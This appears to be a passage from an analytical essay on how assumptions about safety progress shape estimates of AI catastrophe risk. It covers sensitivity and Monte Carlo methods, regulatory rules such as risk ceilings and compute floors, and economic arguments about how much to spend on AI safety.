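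The worst outcomes are often at the corners, where every input is at one end of its range. Suppose the government would start an emergency programme if the chance of catastrophe within 50 years were above 40 percent. Today's hazard could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 percent a year, capability growth could raise it by 2 to 8 percent a year, and safety progress could lower it by 0 to 6 percent a year. With all three in the middle of their ranges, the chance is 16 percent. Moving them one at a time gives results between 8 and 36 percent, so the government would not start the programme. At some of the eight corners, however, the chance is above 40 percent.

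| Capability growth | Safety progress | Hazard starts at 0.1% | Hazard starts at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| 2% | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 8% | 6% | 8% | 23% |
| 8% | 0% | 49% | 87% |

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields that reported sensitivity or uncertainty analyses. About a third varied one input at a time in their sensitivity analysis. This method is adequate if a model is linear, but only 7 percent of the models clearly were. Modellers like the method because they can attribute any change in the result to the input they changed. Changing many inputs together is also more likely to crash the model, though Saltelli and colleagues consider this an advantage because crashes expose errors.

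### Monte Carlo simulation and Sobol indices

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the modeller gives every input a probability distribution, draws a random value for each, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. If every value within the three ranges above is equally likely, about one run in ten gives a chance of catastrophe above 40 percent. The government now knows roughly how likely it is to need the emergency programme.

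The modeller also has to decide whether the inputs are correlated. If the eight corners are equally likely, a quarter of them are above 40 percent. If fast capability growth always brings fast safety progress, none are. If fast capability growth always comes with no safety progress, perhaps because companies are racing, half are. The range of each input is the same in all three cases. Drawing the inputs independently is therefore an assumption about the world, here again about whether safety improves as a by-product of capability.

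Sobol indices divide the spread of the results among the inputs. The first-order index of an input X for a result Y is

variance of the average of Y at each value of X / total variance of Y.

The first-order index of an input X is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of X. In the eight equally likely runs, the average chance of catastrophe is 42 percent without safety progress and 10 percent with progress of 6 percent a year. The variance of these two averages is 0.025, compared with 0.073 for all eight runs, so the first-order index of safety progress is 35 percent. The total index also includes all of the input's interactions with other inputs.

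| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Today's hazard | 11% | 16% |
| Capability growth | 35% | 52% |
| Safety progress | 35% | 52% |

The first-order indices add up to 80 percent. Interactions account for the other 20 percent, mostly the one between capability growth and safety progress. On average, raising capability growth from 2 to 8 percent adds 11 percentage points to the risk when safety improves by 6 percent a year, and 52 points when safety doesn't improve. The total indices add up to more than 100 percent because each interaction counts towards every input involved. In a textbook exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), the total indices add up to only 105 percent, so interactions matter much less there.

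Climate economists already use these methods. *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024) calculated first-order and total indices for a model of the economy and the climate. Uncertainty about the social cost of carbon in 2020 (the harm done by emitting one more tonne) came largely from uncertainty about how strongly temperature responds to emissions and how much damage warming does. For emissions, the total indices of these two inputs were much higher than their first-order indices, so varying one input at a time would have understated their importance. The ranking of inputs also depended on the output. One input describing the carbon cycle hardly affected emissions but mattered for temperature and damage.

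An input's sensitivity index depends on how far the modeller lets that input vary. Carbon intensity, the carbon emitted per unit of economic output, had indices below 1 percent throughout, but Pielke and colleagues stopped its decline altogether and found that scenarios relied heavily on it. A low index for safety progress would likewise mean little if the modeller had considered only rates between 7 and 9 percent a year.

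Nobody knows the right distribution for the rate of safety progress, so the modeller should repeat the analysis with several. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) did this for DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used climate-economy model. Climate sensitivity remained the most important input under all the distributions considered. If safety progress also kept its rank across distributions, the modeller could defend the ranking without having to defend any one distribution.

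### How the choice of what to hold fixed reverses a result

When a modeller changes one number in a calibrated model, the model may no longer match its calibration target. The modeller can accept the mismatch or adjust other numbers to remove it. Gan does both, and the choice determines whether a risk ceiling appears to make people safer.

Suppose the productivity of safety research is half Gan's fitted value, so each month adds half as much knowledge. Gan first keeps the hazards of unprotected models fixed. The chance of catastrophe at full speed then rises from 75 to 93.5 percent, because the company has learned less by the time it builds its most dangerous models. The ceiling of 0.0492 a month lowers this by 5.4 points, to 88.1 percent. Gan then rescales the hazards so that the risk at full speed is still 75 percent. The same ceiling now raises the risk by 6.6 points, to 81.6 percent.

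| Research productivity | Fixed hazards: full speed | Fixed hazards: with ceiling | Rescaled hazards: full speed | Rescaled hazards: with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 75% | 64.5% | 75% | 64.5% |
| Half | 93.5% | 88.1% | 75% | 81.6% |
| A quarter | 97.9% | 98.6% | 75% | 95.1% |

The sign changes because rescaling reduces cumulative hazard much more at full speed than with the ceiling. At half productivity, it cuts cumulative hazard from 2.74 to 1.39 at full speed, but only from 2.13 to 1.69 with the ceiling, so the ceiling now gives the higher total. Rescaling makes the models less dangerous but leaves the ceiling unchanged, and the company still spends many months close to it. With the ceiling, rescaling mainly shortens the delay, from 33 months to 25.

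Holding the hazards fixed is right for predicting what happens if safety research disappoints, because the AI systems would be as dangerous as before and people would know less about how to control them. It also suits a modeller who has evidence about the hazards that doesn't depend on an overall forecast, or who wants to estimate the value of better research methods.

Rescaling is right when the modeller trusts the overall forecast more than any of its components. If experts agree on a forecast of 75 percent but disagree about research, someone who believes that research is weak must also believe that the models are less dangerous to begin with, or their forecast would be higher. Rescaling therefore compares different explanations of the same forecast. It is the wrong method after disappointing research results, because those should raise the forecast.

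The productivity level at which the ceiling starts to do harm also depends on the convention. It lies between a quarter and a half of the fitted value with fixed hazards, and between a half and the full value with rescaled hazards. The deadline result is less sensitive to the convention. At half the fitted productivity, the delay far exceeds the permitted 12 months under both conventions.

Gan also reruns the scenario with a takeoff period of 36 months instead of 18, refitting the research yield and lowering the ceiling to 0.0358 a month. Nearly all the main comparisons keep their direction. The exception is the comparison for the ceiling at half productivity with rescaled hazards, which changes from a rise of 6.6 points to a fall of 0.3. The lowest productivity at which any policy could keep both promises falls only from 0.57 to 0.50 of the fitted value. But keeping them with learn-then-replay,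 using all spare compute for safety, means customers lose 43 percent of five years' services instead of 13 percent. A regulator could rely on the feasibility result across this range, but not on the estimate of lost services.

### Ten versions of the safety technology

Gan compares the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works and how long the danger lasts. The table shows how three of them change the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points. In the pause, the company stops capability research and moves its compute to safety.

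| Version | Compute floors | Pause with safety research | Risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | −58.6 | −54.8 | −10.5 |
| Research yield a quarter as high | −15.3 | −20.8 | +24.5 |
| Research yield half as high | −34.7 | −35.0 | +20.8 |
| Research yield 1.5 times as high | −68.1 | −65.5 | −60.1 |
| Yield triples as capability grows | −63.2 | −55.3 | −65.0 |
| Half of knowledge carries over to the final models | −47.2 | −41.9 | +1.9 |
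| Learning grows with the amount of safety compute | −70.9 | −67.8 | −73.7 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | −58.6 | −48.7 | +23.9 |
| A quarter of the hazard comes after takeoff | −60.3 | −54.3 | −19.8 |
| The final model's state hazard continues after takeoff | −64.3 | −55.5 | −52.3 |

Compute floors lower the risk in every version, by 15 to 71 points. The ceiling's effect ranges from raising the risk by 24 points to lowering it by 74. The ceiling lowers the risk more than the floors do in only two versions, by less than three points each time, while the floors' advantage can exceed 50 points. A regulator who cannot tell which version is true has a strong reason to prefer the floors, at least if the only aim is to reduce this risk.

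These figures differ from the half-productivity results in the previous comparison because Gan retunes each rule in each version to use exactly 12 months of delay. At half productivity, the original ceiling would cause a delay of 25 months, so Gan has to loosen it. The looser ceiling raises the risk by 20.8 points instead of 6.6. Retuning suits a regulator who knows how research works before setting the rule, but a regulator who has to commit first needs the results for a fixed rule.

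"Always" also covers only the yields Gan tries, the lowest of which is a quarter of the fitted one. Floors can raise the risk when people learn nothing from slowing down, as the earlier runs with almost useless research showed.

Each version except the main scenario changes one feature, so the comparison is itself a one-at-a-time design. For example, no version combines a low yield with knowledge that loses its value. Such combinations can matter. In Gan's results on pauses, a rising yield and fading knowledge together delay the best time to start much more than either does alone.

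### How much learning is free

All ten versions keep ψ, the share of usual learning that needs no dedicated compute, at one half. The following calculation, which is not Gan's, varies ψ and keeps the ceiling, the deadline and the fitted yield at their main-scenario values.

With all compute in safety research, learning is faster than usual by a factor of

ψ + (1 − ψ) × √20.

The regulator needs 4.05 units of knowledge within 30 months, and the usual allocation provides 0.0861 a month. The lowest productivity at which any policy could keep both promises is therefore

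4.05 / (0.0861 × 30 × [ψ + (1 − ψ) × √20]).

The last column applies the same change to learn-then-replay, with all spare compute in safety.

| Share of learning that is free (ψ) | Minimum learning time at fitted productivity | Lowest productivity, any policy | Lowest productivity, learn-then-replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 months | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 13.0 months | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 17.2 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
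| 0.75 | 25.2 months | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 47.0 months | 1.57 | 1.84 |

Free learning makes the regulator's promises harder to keep, because extra effort cannot speed it up. If all learning is free, the company needs 47 months however it divides its compute, so at the fitted productivity no policy lets the regulator keep both promises. The same is true whenever more than about 84 percent of learning is free. Learn-then-replay works only below about 75 percent, and between the two values the calculation does not settle whether another policy would work.

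The fitted yield can stay the same in every row because Gan estimates it from a pause in which the company keeps its usual safety share, and at that share learning proceeds at the same speed whatever ψ is. The AI Futures Project's figures therefore contain no information about ψ, even though ψ determines whether the regulator can keep both promises. Holding the ceiling fixed, however, is a choice. Gan set it so that complying would take exactly 12 months of delay, and with more free learning the ceiling would have to be looser to meet that target.

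Diminishing returns can have a similar effect. The parameter α determines how much extra safety compute helps. If α falls from one half to one quarter while ψ stays at one half, the lowest productivity for any policy rises from 0.57 to about 1. But if ψ is 1, changing α makes no difference, so a modeller has to vary the two together.

The value of ψ also changes what a pause achieves. If the company gives all its compute to customers, learning stops when ψ is 0 and continues at its usual speed when ψ is 1. There is therefore little reason to require safety research during a pause if safety mostly improves by itself. If safety depends on effort, a pause without that research has little benefit apart from the effect of growing compute.

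### "Dissolving AI Risk" and independent draws

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by the modeller who built the race between alignment and catastrophe, applies Monte Carlo methods to Carlsmith's chain of premises. It uses a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk and 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picks one answer at random for each of six steps, usually from different people, and multiplies the answers together. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7 percent chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, but the essay's headline figure, the geometric mean of the simulations, is only 1.6 percent.

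The essay is right that a chain of probabilities produces a lopsided distribution. One answer of 10 percent caps the whole product at 10 percent, however high the other answers are. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3 percent, while about 5 percent had a risk of at least 50 percent. The modeller's advice, which does not depend on the headline figure, is that funders should prepare separate strategies for low-risk and high-risk worlds and spend more on finding out which kind we live in.

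The headline figure, a geometric mean, is a poor guide to action. In the comments on *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, one reader argued that anyone placing a bet should use the ordinary mean, which was 9.65 percent. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to have a 1 percent or a 49 percent chance of winning. Its overall chance of winning is 25 percent, but the geometric mean, calculated from the odds as in the essay, is about 9 percent. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, a gambler who used the geometric mean would turn down a profitable bet. The same reasoning applies to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. The modeller replied that both averages hide the distribution, which was the essay's main point.

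The ordinary mean is also puzzling, because it is about half what it should be if the draws are independent. The mean of the products would then equal the product of the means, which is about 18.7 percent, so something else in the calculation must have lowered it. When the modeller later kept each person's six answers together, the ordinary mean was about 17 percent and the geometric mean about 2.3 percent.

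The most serious objection is to drawing the parameters independently. The essay calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Safety progress is an obvious source of correlation, because successful research could make systems easier to align, help developers catch early failures and help people regain control afterwards. Suppose a catastrophe requires all three of these safeguards to fail, and each has a 30 percent chance of failing if progress is fast and an 80 percent chance if it is slow. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, drawing the failures independently gives an average risk of 0.55³, or 17 percent. Drawing the speed of progress first and applying it to all three gives 27 percent.

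The essay's own checks do not test its most doubtful assumption, that the steps are independent. The modeller reran the simulation with estimates from 14 self-described experts and with those of Carlsmith and his reviewers, and also merged some of the steps. Very low-risk worlds remained common each time, but these runs still drew the remaining steps independently, so they tested only how much the result depends on the data and the number of steps. The correlations among the survey answers were fairly weak, which is some reassurance about the respondents' opinions but less about the world, where one research success could change several steps at once.

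The same reader pointed out that a 10 percent risk could mean equal chances of a world with 1 percent risk and a world with 19 percent risk, or a 90 percent chance of a world with 0.1 percent risk and a 10 percent chance of one with 99.1 percent risk. In either case, modellers can't tell how useful a policy would be until they specify what it can change. This applies to any simulation of safety progress. The reader advised varying the things the policy cannot control, estimating its effect in each case, and then averaging the results.

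A sensitivity analysis of safety progress should draw the difficulty of alignment at random and let the policy determine research effort. A modeller who instead draws a rate of safety progress, and uses the same rate with and without a pause, has assumed that the pause does not change that rate. Thousands of random draws would not reveal this assumption, because it is the same in every draw.

### Reporting the result

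Saltelli and colleagues found that researchers in medicine and economics often run a full Monte Carlo simulation to measure uncertainty, then rank the inputs by moving them one at a time. They could get a better ranking by plotting the simulation results they already have against each input. Saltelli and colleagues also warn that a wide range of results can be embarrassing, which tempts modellers to narrow the input ranges until the output looks useful. Modellers can guard against this by fixing the ranges, and the reasons for them, before seeing how they affect the recommendation.

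Percentage points can understate an effect when the risk is already high. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, with fixed hazards, Gan's ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe by only 0.7 points, from 97.9 to 98.6 percent. Yet it raises the cumulative hazard from about 3.9 to 4.3, and the same increase would raise a 50 percent risk to 67 percent. Reporting the cumulative hazard beside the probability avoids this problem.

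A single output can also hide sensitivity, as the best delay does in Bostrom's simple model.

Flip values are more useful to a decision-maker than a list of scenarios, provided the modeller states what stayed fixed. For Gan's regulator, the modeller should report that at the fitted productivity, with a ceiling of 0.0492 a month and 12 months of permitted delay, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy if more than about 84 percent of learning is free. The modeller should also state that the 84 percent threshold assumes α is one half, and that nobody has measured ψ, so that a reader who disagrees knows which number to dispute.

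## How the assumption changes the estimated value of safety work

To decide how much to spend on AI safety, a donor or government has to compare the future with the work it would fund to the future without that work. If safety would improve anyway, the extra work can remove less danger. But faster progress without the extra work also makes people more likely to survive to enjoy its benefits. Which effect is larger depends on what the work achieves.

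### Bringing progress forward or speeding it up

Some safety work makes progress that others would have made later. If a team publishes this year what the field would otherwise have learned next year, and other researchers build on it at once, safety stays one year ahead of where it would have been. Other work permanently raises the rate of progress, for example by training researchers who go on to train others.

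The table is an original calculation. It uses the earlier example of a hazard that starts at 1 percent a year and halves at regular intervals, and gives gains in percentage points of long-run survival.

| Halving time | Survive forever without the extra work | Gain from one year's advance | Gain from a rate one tenth higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 87% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 20 years | 75% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
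| 50 years | 49% | 0.5 | 3.3 |

Work that advances safety progress by a year is worth most if safety is already improving quickly and least if it is improving slowly. The order is reversed for work that raises the rate of improvement.

Advancing safety progress by one year lets the world skip a year at today's hazard, which removes about 0.01 from the cumulative hazard whatever the halving time. This multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.01, so the absolute gain is largest where survival is already likely. Making safety progress one tenth faster puts safety a further year ahead every ten years. If the hazard halves every 10 years, most of the danger has passed before these extra years add up to much, whereas with a halving time of 50 years they keep removing danger for a century or more.

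Most of the gain depends on the higher rate lasting. If the rate returns to normal after ten years, the gain in the 50-year case falls from 3.3 points to about half a point. The ranking also depends on the range of scenarios. Once the halving time exceeds about 70 years, the gain from a higher rate starts to shrink, because too few worlds survive to benefit. With no background progress, the gain is zero, because raising a rate of zero by a tenth leaves it at zero.

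### When somebody else would have done it

Suppose a team finds a technique that lowers the hazard by 5 percent from now on. If nobody else would ever have found it, the team can take credit for the whole reduction. If another team would have found it five years later, the first team can take credit only for the reduction during those five years.

| Halving time | Gain if nobody else would find it | Gain if others would find it in five years | Share of the gain that remains |
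|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.63 points | 0.18 points | 29% |
| 20 years | 1.09 points | 0.17 points | 16% |
| 50 years | 1.78 points | 0.12 points | 7% |

The correction matters most when the hazard falls slowly, because most of the danger then comes after the other team's discovery. But a field that progresses slowly is also less likely to produce the same technique within five years, so a modeller who assumes both slow progress and quick rediscovery needs a reason for combining them.

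In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán raises a harder case, in which an action lowers risk for ten years but somebody else would have taken the same action in year 5. He leaves open how much the first action achieves. Crediting it with all ten years overstates its effect, and crediting it with only the first four can overstate it too. The later action would have protected years 5 to 14, so acting early gains protection in years 1 to 4 but loses it in years 11 to 14, unless somebody renews it. If the hazard is constant, the gain and the loss nearly cancel. If the hazard halves every 20 years, the net benefit is about 13 percent of the benefit calculated by crediting the action with all ten years.

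### Thorstad's argument

So far, we have measured the value of safety work by how much it raises the chance of surviving forever, but surviving forever is possible only if the hazard falls far enough. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad asks what reducing risk is worth if the hazard doesn't fall that far. The argument has five steps.

1. Existential risk this century is high, say 20 percent.
2. Getting through the century is worth only as much as the future that follows.
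3. If later centuries are equally dangerous, that future is short.
4. It is long only if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there.
5. The usual reasons for expecting such a fall are weak.

Thorstad concludes that people who think present risk is high lack good grounds to claim that reducing it would be astronomically valuable. Reducing it might still be well worth paying for.

The third step relies on a simple model that Thorstad takes from Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future, measured in centuries, is (1 − r)/r, which is 4 when the risk is 20 percent and 999 when it is 0.1 percent.

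Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth and does nothing afterwards. At 20 percent risk, the chance of surviving the century rises from 80 to 82 percent, and survivors can expect five centuries of value, counting this one, so the action is worth 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. At 2 percent risk, the chance rises only from 98 to 98.2 percent, but survivors can expect 50 centuries of value, so the action is again worth a tenth of a century. The results match because higher risk increases the action's effect on the chance of survival by the same factor that it reduces the value survivors can expect.

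Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If value grows with the square of time, the same action is worth 4.5 centuries at a risk of 20 percent and nearly 50,000 at 0.2 percent, so it is still worth less when the risk is higher. Even an action that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five ninths of a century at 20 percent, because each later century would remain almost as dangerous as before.

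The change that helps most is a time of perils, in which the risk stays at 20 percent for N centuries and then drops. Nearly all the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then comes from

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × (value of the safe future).

The table gives Thorstad's results for a cut of one tenth, in centuries of present value.

| Length of the time of perils | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
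|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever happens today.

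### Reasons for expecting the risk to fall

Sagan and Ord, as Thorstad reads them, hope that humanity will become wise enough to manage its power. Thorstad's main complaint is that neither explains how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. One possible explanation is greater international unity, which would give leaders more people to care about. In a united world, leaders of a country with 5 percent of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to care about, and leaders of India or China less than seven times as many. Thorstad considers this effect far too small. But Thorstad assumes that unity would reduce risk only by widening leaders' concern. If countries build dangerous technology because they fear one another, uniting them would remove a cause of the risk, which could then fall by much more than a factor of twenty.

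The economic argument is that safety is a luxury, so richer societies buy more of it. Besides the earlier objections about consumption and poor policy, Thorstad objects that safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth, and Ord, who takes existential risk very seriously, advises against developing it. AI safety work can carry a similar risk, for example when an experiment also makes models more capable.

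Settling other planets would protect people from natural disasters, but Ord puts natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence in control of Earth. The distances between stars might offer real protection, but only after many millennia.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines it and lists 18 premises that the argument may need. One is that well-aligned AI can solve the other existential risks and keep them solved. The essay considers a low credence in the whole argument reasonable, and warns that relying on it alone may mean acting on a probability below 1 percent. It adds that supporters don't need the argument to be likely to be right, because even a 10 percent chance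 of a vast future can dominate an expected value.

This last point weakens Thorstad's conclusion considerably. Suppose a modeller assigns a 99 percent probability to permanent risk of 20 percent a century, and 1 percent to the best case in the table. The cut of one tenth is then worth 1.7 centuries, 17 times its value under constant risk, and about 94 percent of that comes from the unlikely case. So the expected value isn't necessarily small when the reasons to expect risk to fall are weak, but it depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to set.

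### How much the later path matters

Muñoz Morán's report calculates the value of reducing risk for 20 combinations of risk and growth. The table shows some results for an action that reduces extinction risk by 0.01 percent of its level for five years. The unit is time in a world as valuable as today's.

| Path of extinction risk | Value if each year is worth the same | Value if it grows with the cube of time |
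|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.22% a year | 4.4 hours | 4 months |
| 0.22% for a century, then 0.01% | 78 hours | 54,600 years |
| The same, with a second dangerous century later | 64 hours | 44,100 years |
| "Exponential decay" from 0.22% | 4.6 hours | 7 months |

The first two rows start with the same risk and describe the same action, so the difference in value comes from what happens after the first century. The later fall in risk multiplies the action's value by 18 if each year is worth the same, and by about 160,000 if value grows with the cube of time. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* therefore stresses that the action has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which needs many assumptions.

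Steadily falling risk adds almost nothing to the value of safety work in the last row because the risk falls so slowly. The default settings that Muñoz Morán (2023) published in a companion notebook make it fall by only 0.01 percent of its level a year, so it takes about 6,900 years to halve. If the risk halved every 50 years instead, the value would rise from 4.6 hours to about 40 days over the report's horizon of 120,000 years. With the same halving time but no horizon, the value would be about 900 years, because the notebook's risk then settles at one in a billion a year. The 40-day and 900-year figures are not Muñoz Morán's, but they follow from the same equation.

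The assumed floor matters just as much in the second row. With a floor of 0.01 percent a year, civilisation lasts about 10,000 more years on average after the dangerous century. Lowering the floor to 0.001 percent would make the action nearly ten times as valuable.

Muñoz Morán also varies how long the action's effect lasts. Extending it from five years to 50 raises the action's value in the second row tenfold, but extending it from 50 years to 500 only slightly more than doubles the value, because the dangerous period ends after a century. Muñoz Morán suspects that effects rarely last longer than 50 years, partly because someone else is likely to achieve something similar eventually.

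### Jones's case for spending now

A different approach values only people who are already alive, so it needs no assumption about distant centuries. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, assumes a single danger at the end of a period of about ten years. Society can spend a share x of GDP each year to reduce it. The risk of extinction is

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−ax)].

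Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and a is how effective the spending is. Jones sets δ₀ at 1 percent and φ at one half, and chooses a so that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Jones values a life at $10 million, the usual figure in US policy, which is about 180 times a person's yearly consumption.

With these values, the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Jones then runs 10 million Monte Carlo simulations, drawing δ₀ from 0 to 2 percent, φ from 0 to 1, the share removed by a year's GDP from 0 to 99 percent, the period from 5 to 20 years, and the value of life from 0.5 to 1.5 times the standard figure. The best plan is to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year in 65 percent of the runs and nothing in 33 percent. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs.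 *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise finds that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety.

The result barely depends on whether humanity is in a time of perils. If the same 1 percent risk recurred every decade, a person with 30 years left would lose only about 1 percent of those years on average, so surviving the first decade would be worth nearly as much as before.

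The result depends on how Jones's January 2025 draft counts the cost. By the draft's figures, removing all of a 1 percent risk is worth about 1.2 years' GDP, or 12 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Yet the recommended plan costs 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years and removes only a third of the risk. The discrepancy arises because the equation weighs the value of people's remaining lives against only one year of lost consumption instead of ten.

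If all ten years of cost are counted, the best plan at a risk of 1 percent, with Jones's other values unchanged, is to spend nothing. A risk of 5 percent justifies spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and a risk of 10 percent justifies 15.8 percent. Across Jones's ranges, spending nothing would be best in about 85 percent of runs, instead of 33 percent. If the risk could be as high as 10 percent, that share would be about half. The claim that most cases justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP therefore does not hold for the draft's main ranges once the full cost is included.

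Large spending can still be worthwhile. The AI researchers whose survey Jones cites gave median risks of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Jones's assumption about effectiveness is also more pessimistic than that of Shulman and Thornley, who estimate that spending $400 billion over a decade would reduce total existential risk, from all sources, by at least 0.1 percentage points. That sum is about 1.4 percent of one year's US GDP. On Jones's valuation of life, the reduction would be worth more than eight times that amount to Americans alone. The case for spending depends heavily on how much it reduces risk.

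### If part of the reduction comes free

In Jones's model, δ₀ is the risk if society spends nothing, but survey respondents' estimates may already allow for the safety work they expect. Some of the removable risk might also disappear through commercial fixes or work that others will do anyway. The following table adds this free progress to Jones's equation and counts all ten years of cost.

| Share of removable risk that disappears anyway | Best yearly spending if δ₀ is 10% | Lowest δ₀ that justifies any spending |
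|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% of GDP | 2.4% |
| Half | 8.3% of GDP | 4.7% |
| Three quarters | 0.6% of GDP | 9.5% |

At a risk of 10 percent, the best amount to spend on safety work falls to zero when about 76 percent of the removable risk would disappear without that spending. The progress that happens anyway removes the risk that would have been cheapest to remove, so a smaller benefit has to justify the cost of the remaining work.

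In the table, 10 percent is the risk without any safety work. If it is instead a forecast that already assumes half of the removable risk will disappear, the risk without that progress is 13.3 percent, and the best extra spending rises from 8.3 to about 11.5 percent of GDP. A funder who subtracts free progress from a forecast that already includes it will spend too little.

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a comment on Jones's paper, the economist Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks whether private decisions are inefficient and what harms or benefits they pass on to others. This matters because Jones's x is society's total spending on safety, including what companies already spend. If companies bear enough of the danger to spend the right amount themselves, public money may just replace theirs. If most of the harm would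 fall on others, little of the reduction in risk will happen without public money. Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1 percent of US GDP, so spending 1 percent of GDP on safety would have equaled all AI investment.

Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops. Jones's 2024 model, described earlier, makes the opposite simplification, because the planner cannot buy safety and chooses only how long to run the AI. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), faster growth outweighs the risk of extinction in that model only if extra income keeps much of its value as people get richer, or if AI greatly lengthens their lives.

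When the two choices are combined, safety research can make extinction more likely, contrary to what a funder might expect. Suppose that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, that each doubling of income is equally valuable, and that a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption. If AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction a year, the planner in the 2024 model uses it for 40 years and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction. If safety research halves the yearly risk, the planner uses AI for 140 years and accepts a 50 percent chance. The planner is still better off, because the extra growth outweighs the extra risk.
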